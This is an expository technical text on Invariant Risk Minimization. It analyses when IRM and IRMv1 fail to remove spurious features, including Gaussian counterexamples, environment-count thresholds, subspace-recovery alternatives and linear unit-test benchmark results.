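Better conditioning helps only if the right predictor minimises the objective. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, constructed a Gaussian model in which this fails if there are no more environments than spurious dimensions. Some predictor that uses spurious features then has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so an optimiser that always found the global minimum would return the wrong predictor.

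### The model

The label $y$ is +1 with a fixed probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Given the label, there are two groups of Gaussian features:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The features in $z_c$ are invariant, with the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The $d_s$ features in $z_s$ are spurious, and both their mean $\mu_e$ and their variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. In the cow example, $z_c$ would describe the animal and $z_s$ its surroundings, and each country would have its own $\mu_e$. The learner observes $x = f(z_c, z_s)$, where $f$ never maps two different sets of features to the same input. The learner has infinite data from each environment, so there is no sampling noise.

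By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label in environment $e$ are

$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{2\mu_e^\top z_s}{\sigma_e^2} + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The best coefficients on the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those on the spurious features $z_s$, $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, change. The optimal invariant predictor leaves out the spurious features, but IRM's constraint does not necessarily remove them. Although no single set of coefficients on $z_s$ is right everywhere, the representation can combine the spurious features before the classifier uses them, and some combinations have the same best coefficient in every environment.

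### A combination with a stable coefficient

Suppose that $f$ is linear, and take the representation $(z_c,\ p^\top z_s)$ for a vector $p$ of length 1. Given the label, $p^\top z_s$ is Gaussian with mean $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its best coefficient is $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. This is the same in every environment if

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, m \quad \text{for all } e$$

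with a single constant $m$. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns. If $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent, they have a solution for $m = 1$, and dividing it by its length gives $p$. The shortest solution gives the largest $m$ and therefore the most informative feature.

The classifier with coefficients $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ on $z_c$ and $2m$ on $p^\top z_s$ is now optimal in every training environment, so it satisfies IRM's constraint exactly and its IRMv1 penalty is zero. Its loss is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor because it also uses $p^\top z_s$, which helps predict the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for both the logistic loss and the error rate. Changing $\lambda$ makes no difference, since the penalty is zero for both predictors.

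The gain can be large. With balanced labels, a predictor that uses only $p^\top z_s$ has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in any environment where $\sigma_e m > \|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. In simulations with unit variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this typically held until the number of environments reached roughly $d_s$ minus the number of invariant features, which would be about 95 environments for 100 spurious and 5 invariant features.

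V-REx, which penalises the variance of the losses across training environments, has the same problem. If the spurious variances are equal, the predictor built on $p$ has the same loss in every training environment, so its penalty is also zero.

### Two spurious features and two environments

Let the spurious means be $\mu_1 = (1,0)$ and $\mu_2 = (0,1)$, with unit variances and balanced labels. The best coefficients on the two spurious features are $(2,0)$ in the first environment and $(0,2)$ in the second, so neither feature is stable by itself. Their sum is. With $p = (1,1)/\sqrt2$,

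$$p^\top\mu_1 = p^\top\mu_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},$$

and the best coefficient on $p^\top z_s$ is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ in both environments. In a third environment with mean $(-1,-1)$, however, $p^\top\mu_3 = -\sqrt2$ and the best coefficient is −2.83. The classifier learned from the first two has the wrong sign there.

Adding one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1 gives these accuracies:

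| Features used | Environments 1 and 2 | Third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% |
| Invariant feature and $p^\top z_s$ | 81% | 19% |
| $p^\top z_s$ only | 76% | 8% |

The predictor with 81% training accuracy is also the ERM solution among linear predictors. The two environments mirror each other, so the best linear classifier on the pooled data gives both spurious features equal weight, and that weight matches the one in the 81% predictor. Since the ERM solution has the lowest loss and zero penalty, it minimises the IRMv1 objective for every $\lambda$. The logistic loss is convex in a linear predictor's weights, so even plain gradient descent with $\lambda = 0$ reaches this solution.

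Training on the third environment too rules out $p$, because $p^\top\mu_3$ would have to equal $1/\sqrt2$ but equals $-\sqrt2$. No other direction works either. A vector that works in all three environments must have both components equal to $m$, and the third equation then becomes $-2m = m$, so $m = 0$ and the vector is zero.

A third environment with mean $(0.5, 0.5)$ or $(3,-2)$ would not have helped, because both points lie on the line through $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and $p^\top\mu$ is constant along that line. Any number of environments with unit variances and means on the line would leave $p$ available.

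How much a new environment helps therefore depends on where its mean lies. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with the matrix

$$F = \sum_{e<e'} (\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top,$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is zero if the environments leave some spurious direction unchanged. With $E$ environments the rank of $F$ is at most $E-1$, so a positive smallest eigenvalue requires more than $d_s$ of them. For $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ alone the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is $p$. Adding the mean $(-1,-1)$ makes the eigenvalues 9 and 3. Adding $(0.5, 0.6)$ instead makes them 3.01 and 0.01, which rules $p$ out with infinite data but provides very little evidence against it in a finite sample.

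Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference between two environments' means in any one coordinate. In a linear Gaussian model with $E$ environments and $k$ invariant dimensions out of $d$, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of examples per environment needed to recover the invariant features scales as $k(d-k)/(E\gamma^2)$. This assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ is at least of order $\gamma^2$, so that the environments differ in every spurious direction. Halving all the differences between environments quadruples the number of examples needed per environment, while doubling the number of equally varied environments only halves it.

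### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when $E > d_s$, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. The proof assumes that the means are in general position (in two dimensions, no three lie on a line). It also assumes that a ratio computed from the variances and the means differs between at least two environments.

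That second condition can't hold when $E = d_s + 1$, because the ratio is then the same for every environment. If all the spurious variances are equal, $d_s + 1$ environments are still enough, because the constraint forces the representation to map every difference $\mu_e - \mu_{e'}$ to zero, and in general position these differences span all the spurious directions. If the variances differ, $d_s + 1$ environments can be too few.

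A small example shows this. Take one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. With balanced labels, a Gaussian score equals the log-odds of the label exactly when its variance is twice its mean. The score

$$(1+\sqrt2)\,z_c + z_s$$

has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the second. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint in both, with accuracies of 90% and 93%, compared with 84% for the optimal invariant predictor. If the spurious means change sign, its accuracy falls to 71% and 56%. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that the optimal invariant predictor is the global minimum of IRM's objective if and only if $E > d_s$. With unequal variances, the general guarantee starts one environment later, at $d_s+2$.

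Their experiment is consistent with a threshold near $d_s$. They used three invariant features, which gave 71.9% accuracy, and six spurious ones, which gave 99.8% as long as the correlations held. IRM performed like ERM with up to six environments, but with more than six it did much better than ERM when the correlations were reversed. They had to tune $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully, since training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution. Occasionally IRM found the invariant solution with exactly six environments. They suspect that the non-invariant predictor with the lower objective is then a single point, which the optimiser may miss, ending up with a better predictor at a higher objective value.

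The original guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues applies to regression. The label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise $\varepsilon$ that is independent of them, and the $d$-dimensional input $X$ is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features. Besides the count of more than $d - r + d/r$ environments for a representation of rank $r$, the guarantee requires linear general position, which means that for every non-zero vector $u$,

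$$\dim \operatorname{span}\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,u - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon] \,\big\}_{e} > d - r.$$

Here $u$ is the difference between a candidate's weights and the correct ones, and each vector in the set is half the gradient of the squared loss in one environment. The representation has to map all these gradients to zero for a shared classifier to be optimal in every environment. A representation of rank $r$ maps only $d-r$ dimensions to zero, so the candidate is not feasible if the gradients span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that second-moment matrices violating the condition form a set of measure zero.

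Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing in IRM's objective controls the rank of the representation, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the solution IRM selects. The original condition also requires more environments than the Gaussian model does. With 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, it requires more than 100 environments for a representation of rank 10, compared with 92 in the Gaussian model with unequal variances. If the features sit in a much larger input space, such as the pixels of an image, the number of environments required by the original condition grows with the size of that space.

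### An exponentially small penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom from nonlinear representations, but they could not find a condition under which to prove it. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a reason to doubt it by constructing a predictor that is invariant on almost all the training data but uses spurious features almost everywhere else.

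The construction places a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\,\sigma_e^2 d_s}$ around $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$ for every environment, with some $\epsilon > 1$. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at a distance of about $\sigma_e\sqrt{d_s}$ from its mean, so nearly all training examples fall inside the balls. The representation outputs $(z_c, 0)$ inside the balls and $(z_c, z_s)$ outside them. The classifier on top has the ERM coefficients, so the full predictor equals the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside.

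The fraction of training examples outside the balls is at most

$$\tau = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_s\,\min\{\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right),$$

and with unit variances the average penalty is at most of order

$$\tau^2\left(c_\epsilon\, d_s + \frac1E\sum_e\|\mu_e\|^2\right),$$

where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$. The penalty thus contains the squared gradient's factor $\tau^2$, whose exponent is $-d_s/4$ for $\epsilon = 2$:

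| $d_s$ | Bound $\tau$ on the fraction outside | Factor $\tau^2$ in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 100 | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ |
| 1,000 | $5\times10^{-55}$ | $3\times10^{-109}$ |

At $\epsilon = 1.1$, the bound $\tau$ is still 0.29 even with $d_s = 1{,}000$. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the penalty smaller but also enlarges the balls, so a new environment has to be further away before the predictor fails.

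For unit variances, the theorem applies to a new environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. In that environment, the predictor equals the ERM predictor on all but a fraction $q = 2E\,e^{-\delta^2}/(\sqrt\pi\,\delta)$ of the inputs. With ten environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005. This bound is conservative because the proof uses a variance of $d_s$ for a one-dimensional projection whose variance is 1. With the correct variance, $q$ also shrinks exponentially with $d_s$.

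The error rate exceeds 97.5% minus $q$ if the new mean is a sufficiently large negative combination of the training means and the ERM classifier does reasonably well in each training environment. An exact mirror image of one training environment does not cause this failure, because there is also a ball around $-\mu_e$.

Finite precision is one reason an optimiser can fail to avoid this predictor. Single-precision arithmetic resolves relative differences of about $10^{-7}$, and its smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. At $d_s = 1{,}000$, the penalty is lost to rounding before it is added to the loss.

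The data contain too little information, so more precise arithmetic would not solve the problem. At $d_s = 100$ and $\epsilon = 2$, a million training examples include on average at most four outside the balls, and at $d_s = 1{,}000$ they include essentially none. When no training example lies outside the balls, the constructed predictor and the optimal invariant predictor give identical outputs on every training example, so their losses and penalties are equal. Parameters that affect only the outputs outside the balls then receive no gradient.

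Raising $\lambda$ cannot separate the two predictors on such a dataset either. With infinite data it could, but $\lambda$ would have to be about $1/\tau$, ignoring factors polynomial in $d_s$, because using the spurious features outside the balls can lower the loss by an amount of order $\tau$, while the penalty is of order $\tau^2$. For a thousand dimensions, $1/\tau$ is around $10^{54}$. The spurious outputs are almost always zero, which also explains the badly conditioned Gramian that Khezeli and colleagues found in this construction.

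The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that gradient descent finds it. Far from the training data, a real network's behaviour depends on its architecture and initialisation, and hardly at all on the objective. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise where the training data lie. The result is therefore less relevant to datasets in which every environment contains similar images in different proportions. However, IRMv1 can fail even when environments overlap, as it does in their two-input example, where every environment contains all four combinations of the two inputs.

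### The gap between IRMv1 and full IRM

IRMv1 fails in the example with two binary inputs because it checks only rescalings of the output. Kamath and colleagues look at predictors whose output changes sign when both inputs do. Four of these satisfy the IRMv1 condition with the squared loss: the zero predictor, the invariant one and two that use the spurious input $X_2$. Full IRM admits only the first two, so it would choose the invariant predictor.

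Adding environments can change which solution has the lowest loss, but it can't remove the false solutions. With a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 would select the invariant predictor if $X_2$ disagreed with the label between 29% and 71% of the time on average across the training environments. In the failing example, the average is below that range.

Replacing IRMv1 with full IRM does not help in the linear Gaussian model. With balanced labels, the log-odds of the label given any linear score are a multiple of that score, so if no rescaling improves the score, no other function of it does. The predictor built on $p$ therefore satisfies the full IRM constraint. The IRMv1 penalty can be weaker than the constraint it replaces, and, separately, the constraint itself can allow spurious features when there are too few environments.

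Kamath and colleagues also show that two environments can be enough. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, and their probabilities are analytic functions of some environment parameters (meaning that a power series describes them locally), then the solutions of full IRM on almost any two environments are invariant across the whole family of environments. Their proof for IRMv1 needs training environments that fill a region of the parameter space, as does their proof for full IRM with continuous inputs. The two-environment result therefore does not contradict the Gaussian count, because Gaussian inputs are continuous. If the probabilities are continuous but not analytic, even infinitely many training environments can fail to determine the invariant predictors.

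Full IRM can also choose the wrong predictor among those that really are invariant. In another of their examples, both $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are invariant. The squared loss, which they multiply by one half, is 0.47 in every environment for the first and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$ for the second, where $\theta_e$ varies between environments. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

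### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM compares environments only through their best classifiers. Other methods compare the distributions of the features, and can need far fewer environments if, for a given label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such methods for the linear Gaussian model.

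The simpler one, ISR-Mean, computes the average input of the positive examples in each environment. These averages differ only because of the spurious features. A principal component analysis finds the directions in which they do not differ, and ERM then fits a classifier on those directions alone. ISR-Mean needs $d_s+1$ environments with means in general position, which is little better than IRM, but it works with unequal variances. In the example with one spurious feature and two environments, the averages differ only in $z_s$, so ISR-Mean discards it. Each step is an eigenvalue problem or a convex fit, so ISR-Mean avoids the local minima of IRMv1. The user has to know the number of invariant dimensions or infer it from a gap in the eigenvalues.

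ISR-Cov uses covariances instead. If the input is $x = Az_c + Bz_s$, the covariance given the label is $\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's gives

$$(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

which contains only the spurious directions. Two environments are enough for any $d_s$, provided that their spurious variances differ. With the means $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and unit variances, the difference is zero and ISR-Cov learns nothing from it.

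A later extension, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), reduces the number of environments for ISR-Mean to $\lceil d_s/K\rceil + 1$ when there are $K$ classes. Each class contributes its own differences between environments, so 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes would need 11 environments instead of 101. This works only if the class means shift in different directions. In the two-class model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the two means are mirror images, so the second class adds no new direction.

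Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, take a different route and change the spurious covariance from $\sigma_e^2I$ to

$$\bar\Sigma_e + G_eG_e^\top,$$

where $\bar\Sigma_e$ is an arbitrary matrix of bounded size and $G_e$ has independent standard Gaussian entries. The random term makes it unlikely that the spurious features have matching covariances in several environments by accident or by design.

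Their algorithm divides the environments into separate groups. In the first round it looks for the largest set of directions in which the second moments, given the label, are equal across the environments in one group, and it discards the rest. It repeats this on the remaining directions with a new group each round. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the excess dimensions, so the number of rounds grows like $\log d_s$. The number of environments per round contributes at most further logarithmic factors to the total. The guarantee assumes infinite data in each environment, a known number of invariant dimensions and an exact solution to the matching problem in every round.

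Chen and colleagues show that ERM and IRM still fail in this model with up to $d_s$ environments. If the spurious means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, there is a spurious direction $u$ with $u^\top\Sigma_e u = u^\top\mu_e$ in every training environment, where $\Sigma_e$ is the spurious covariance, so the best coefficient on $u$ is the same in all of them, as it was for $p$. For ERM, they show that under certain parameters any linear classifier above a certain training accuracy is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means change sign. The random covariances thus contain information that identifies the invariant features, but IRM's objective does not use it. Chen and colleagues mention an even simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but they consider it too brittle to use elsewhere.

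Matching distributions fails when the distribution of the invariant features changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected distribution matching for this reason, since the variance of the cause $X_1$ in their regression differs between environments, and they designed IRM to tolerate such changes. Real images and text do not follow a linear Gaussian model, so Wang and colleagues applied their methods to the features of trained networks. They report that ISR-Mean consistently raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in two image datasets and one text dataset, although their theorems do not cover these cases.

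## Six linear test problems with a varying number of environments and dimensions

The threshold of $d_s+1$ environments comes from proofs that assume infinite data and an optimiser that always finds the global minimum. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) tested actual training on six linear problems small enough to work out the right answer. IRMv1 performed close to chance on four of them.

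### The problems and the training procedure

By default each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and three environments.

Example 1 extends the regression with $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ to five causes and five effects. In environment $e$ the causes have variance $\sigma_e^2$. A random matrix turns them into five intermediate variables, with added noise of the same variance, and the label is proportional to the sum of these variables. A second random matrix turns them into the effects, with added noise of variance 1 in every environment. The values of $\sigma_e$ are 0.1, 1.5 and 2. (The formulas in the paper give these as variances and divide the sum by five. But the oracle's errors of 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93 match $5\sigma_e^2$, which is the noise in a plain sum if they are standard deviations.)

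Example 2 is a numerical version of the cows and camels problem. Five features describe the animal and five the background, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and noise of variance 0.1. The animal features are then multiplied by 0.01. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the three environments, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples. The label depends only on the sign of the sum of the animal features.

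Example 3 is close to the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with equal variances. The invariant features have means of ±0.1, with the sign set by the label. The spurious features have random means of typical size 1, redrawn for each environment. The noise again appears as a variance of 0.1, which would give even the best invariant predictor an error of 24%. A standard deviation of 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues state, would give 1.3%, which is much closer to the oracle errors in the experiments.

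The other three problems (1s, 2s and 3s) are rotated versions of the first three. A random rotation, the same in every environment, mixes all ten inputs, so no single input is invariant any more.

Aubin and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples per environment and trained each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings, using 10,000 Adam updates per setting. They repeated the whole process, including data generation, 50 times. Every update used the full training set, so mini-batch noise cannot explain any of the failures. They shuffled the spurious features among the test examples.

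They chose the hyperparameters on unshuffled validation data. In Examples 1 and 3, this favours settings under which the model keeps using the spurious features, because those features still lower the validation error.

These are the test errors in the first environment (mean squared error for Examples 1 and 1s, and the share of wrong answers for the rest):

| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
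|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 4.47 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Example 1s | 1.61 | 0.19 | 4.55 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Example 2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Example 3s | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

### Example 1: two environments are enough

IRMv1 removed about 90% of ERM's excess error over the oracle in the first environment, 76% in the second and 69% in the third. It did this with three environments and five spurious dimensions, although three environments would be too few for that many spurious dimensions in the Gaussian model.

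The structure of Example 1 explains why. The environments differ only in $\sigma_e$, which scales everything except the noise in the effects. The bracket inside the IRMv1 penalty therefore takes the same form as in the two-variable regression,

$$v^\top\Sigma_e v - v^\top b_e = \sigma_e^2\,q(v) + \|v_s\|^2,$$

where $v_s$ contains the weights on the effects and $q$ is the same quadratic function in every environment. If this expression is zero for two different values of $\sigma_e$, then $q(v) = 0$ and every spurious weight is zero. So two environments are enough, however many spurious dimensions there are. The same algebra may also account for part of IRM's success in the twenty-dimensional regressions of Arjovsky and colleagues.

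Aubin and colleagues varied the number of environments from 2 to 10, and IRMv1 and AND-mask performed close to the oracle throughout on Examples 1 and 1s. When they kept three environments and added spurious dimensions, neither method got worse.

The remaining error probably comes from the same poor conditioning as in that regression. For the best choice of $q(v)$, the three penalties add up to only $4.56\,\|v_s\|^4$, which is less than 0.0005 if the spurious weights $v_s$ have norm 0.1. Choosing hyperparameters on unshuffled data makes the problem worse because it favours a small penalty weight.

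IGA did worse than ERM here, and better optimisation would not have helped. Its penalty is not zero at the invariant predictor, because the gradient there with respect to the spurious weights is proportional to $\sigma_e^2$. With five effects, the penalty is zero at a predictor that ignores the causes and reconstructs the label from the effects. IGA's extra gradient step only rescales that predictor. In the sweep over spurious dimensions, IGA's performance collapsed with just one spurious feature. Koyama and Yamaguchi, who invented IGA, left Examples 1 and 1s out of their tests because the distribution of the label given the invariant features changes between environments, which violates the method's assumptions.

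### Changing only the scale of the true weights

The good result on Example 1 depends on the scale of the correct weights on the causes. Arjovsky and colleagues set these weights to 1 in their original experiments, and Aubin and colleagues drew them at random but always on the same scale. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) varied the scale in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*. They used the same kind of regression in four settings, with or without a hidden confounder under each of two noise models, and drew the entries of the true weight matrices from a Gaussian with scale 0.35 or 0.1.

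IRMv1 beat ERM in all four settings with weights at 0.35, but lost to it in all four with weights at 0.1. Stochastic gradient descent on the ERM objective still matched the closed-form solution's performance with the smaller weights, so these alone did not make the problem too hard for gradient descent.

Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 does badly when the true weights are far from its dummy value of 1. But the dummy scale multiplies the model's whole output, and the weights underneath it can take any value, so the objective does not single out true weights of 1. They also mention a badly tuned $\lambda$, and this has some support from the formula. With one input of variance 1 and a true weight $c$, the excess loss is $(v-c)^2$ and the penalty is $4v^2(v-c)^2$. Substituting $v = cu$ turns these into

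$$c^2(u-1)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 4c^4u^2(u-1)^2.$$

The penalty shrinks relative to the loss in proportion to $c^2$. Reducing $c$ from 0.35 to 0.1 makes it about twelve times weaker, so a $\lambda$ tuned at one scale is wrong at the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because a penalty that is too weak would make IRMv1 resemble ERM, and IRMv1 did worse than ERM. A local minimum or one of the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues describe could explain the rest. Only the scale changed, so the number of environments can't be the cause.

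### Example 2: invariant features a hundred times too small

Example 2 is mainly a conditioning problem. With noise of variance 0.1, the second-moment matrix of the five background features has one eigenvalue of 5.1 and four of 0.1. The matrix of the animal features is the same except for a factor of $0.01^2$, so its eigenvalues are 0.00051 and 0.00001. The correlation between animal and background hardly affects the extremes, and the full matrix has a condition number of

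$$\frac{5.1}{0.00001} \approx 5\times10^5.$$

If 0.1 were the standard deviation here as well, the condition number would be about five million.

This figure somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the flattest directions are differences between animal features and the label depends only on the sum of those features. After allowing for the correlation with the background, the eigenvalue that corresponds mostly to the sum is about 0.000077, still about 66,000 times smaller than the largest eigenvalue. At zero weights, the Hessian of the logistic loss is a quarter of the second-moment matrix, so its eigenvalues have the same ratios.

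Let every animal feature have weight $a$ and every background feature weight $b$. Ignoring noise, the animal contributes $\pm0.05a$ to the score and the background $\pm5b$, so a classifier classifies a cow on sand correctly only if $a$ is more than 100 times $b$. Aubin and colleagues write that zero error requires large weights. Tiny animal weights would be enough if $b$ were exactly zero, but the background weights grow first because the gradient for each of them is 94 times as large as the gradient for an animal weight at the start of training.

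Once the background weights fit the pooled data, they contribute about 3.5 to the score, and each animal weight has to exceed 70 to override them. By then the gradient for an animal weight is only about 0.0006. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would need around 120,000 steps, even if the gradient did not shrink further. Adam compensates for small gradients, but each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, an animal weight can reach about 10 in 10,000 updates and about 50 in 50,000.

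Koyama and Yamaguchi ran the tests again with 50,000 updates, using the published code with five data seeds and fifteen model seeds. They report these average test errors:

| Problem and method | 3 environments | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2, ERM | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, IRMv1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Example 2s, ERM | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s, IRMv1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
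| Example 3, ERM | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Example 3, IRMv1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Example 3s, ERM | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Example 3s, IRMv1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training almost solves Example 2 when given five times as many updates. It is slightly slower on the rotated version, where Adam's separate step sizes help less. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo report in *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery* that established algorithms can solve one of the original problems with better-tuned hyperparameters. This is most likely Example 2. AND-mask did best on their own harder set of tests, though Orvieto and Parascandolo helped invent it.

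In Example 2, the animal features determine the label exactly, so an invariant predictor with large weights has almost no loss and almost no penalty. This predictor minimises the training objective of ERM, and that of IRMv1 at every $\lambda$, so too few environments cannot be the cause of the failures on this example. ERM eventually reaches the invariant predictor, but IRMv1 made no progress.

IRMv1's errors suggest fairly clearly that it learned to use only the background instead. A classifier that does this would have errors of 42.8%, 50.0% and 42.2% on the shuffled test data, and IRMv1's errors in the original experiment were 43%, 50% and 42%. In the longer runs, its error rose slightly as environments were added. A background classifier's error should also rise, from an average of 45% with three environments to 47% with ten, because the additional environments have more balanced labels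 on average.

A hump in the penalty is a plausible reason why IRMv1 stays there. Suppose that the animal features alone give a score of $x$ in favour of the correct label. With the logistic loss, the penalty in each environment is

$$\left(\frac{x}{1+e^x}\right)^2,$$

which rises from zero to 0.078 at $x \approx 1.3$ and then falls again. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.8, loss and penalty together have a second minimum near zero output. Scores based on the background meet a similar hump, and the optimiser reaches it through the background weights because their gradients are so much larger. A model stuck there would produce tiny outputs that follow the background. Its error rate would be the same as that of a confident background classifier, since only the sign of the output counts. Comparing the training losses would distinguish the two.

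Adding spurious dimensions made all the methods worse on Examples 2 and 2s until there were as many spurious as invariant features. This is consistent with the scales of the features. If Adam raises all weights at the same speed, the background's contribution to the score grows 20 times as fast as the animal's with one background feature and 100 times as fast with five. By then a classifier relies almost entirely on the background, so more background features can raise its error only slightly.

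Aubin and colleagues also warn that with many spurious dimensions, a model may reach zero training error using only the background, and IRM's penalty could fail to rule it out. This does not happen at the default size, because each environment has 100 to 500 examples whose background does not match the animal, and a linear rule with five background features has no realistic chance of fitting them.

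Other methods do solve Example 2. In the longer runs, AND-mask had no errors on Example 2, but its error rate was 0.45 to 0.47 on the rotated version. When the background weights fit the pooled data, their gradients have different signs in different environments, so AND-mask stops changing them. The animal weights keep growing. Rotation mixes the two kinds of gradient in every coordinate, so AND-mask no longer separates them.

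IGA had no errors on either version. In the original experiment, it had improved sharply with more environments on Example 2 but not on Example 2s. Koyama and Yamaguchi attribute the difference to the longer training and to a step-size parameter that they trained along with the weights. They also set a new search range for IGA's penalty weight, so the comparison with IRMv1 is not entirely fair.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds a penalty on the amount of information in the representation. ERM with this penalty performed close to the oracle on Examples 2 and 2s. This makes sense because the background is redundant when the animal features determine the label.

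ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, the subspace methods of Wang and colleagues, matched the oracle with only a few environments. The factor of 0.01 even helps ISR-Mean, because the class averages of such small features hardly differ between environments.

### Example 3: too few environments

In Example 3, IRMv1 fails at three environments because, as in the Gaussian model, up to five environments leave a stable combination of the five spurious features. The number of environments also determines how strong this combination is. If $m$ is its mean, then for random spurious means $m^2$ has the distribution of

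$$\frac{\chi^2_{d_s-E+1}}{E},$$

where $\chi^2_k$ is the sum of $k$ squared standard Gaussian variables. The combination predicts the label better than the invariant features do if $m^2$ exceeds 0.05. The probability of this is 98% with three environments, 90% with four and 62% with five. A model that relies mainly on such a combination is wrong about half the time once the spurious features are shuffled.

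With three environments, we should therefore expect an error near 0.5 even from a perfect optimiser. With five, a mixture of good and useless runs should average about 0.3. Koyama and Yamaguchi report 0.23 on Example 3 and 0.38 on 3s, with standard deviations of about 0.2, which suggests such a mixture. Five data seeds are few for this problem, because one unlucky draw of the spurious means can raise the average error by 0.1.

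With six environments, no exactly stable combination remains. Aubin and colleagues found that IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the optimum with about this many environments ($d_s+1$). Rotation made no difference to IRMv1, but AND-mask failed on Example 3s. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compared three environments with six. All the methods it tested did poorly on Examples 3 and 3s with three environments, but otherwise IRM did better than ERM.

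Later results make the threshold look less sharp. Wang and colleagues ran the classification problems with 2 to 10 environments and found that their methods matched the oracle once $E$ exceeded 5, while IRMv1 needed more environments. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's runs, IRMv1 still had an error of 0.23 with seven environments, hardly better than ERM's 0.26.

How the hyperparameters were chosen may explain part of this. A spurious rule can have a low validation error without being invariant, because it only needs to point in the right direction in every training environment, and its best coefficient may vary between them. For random means in five dimensions, a linear rule that does so exists with probability 97% with six environments, 89% with seven and 50% with ten. Some of these rules work poorly because an environment's mean lies close to the boundary. The others can have a lower validation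 error than the invariant predictor, which gets 1.3% of the examples wrong, so the selection favours a $\lambda$ too small to remove them. Such rules become rarer as environments are added, which also helps ERM. With ten environments, ERM's error fell to 0.06 on Example 3 and 0.03 on 3s, about the same as IRMv1's.

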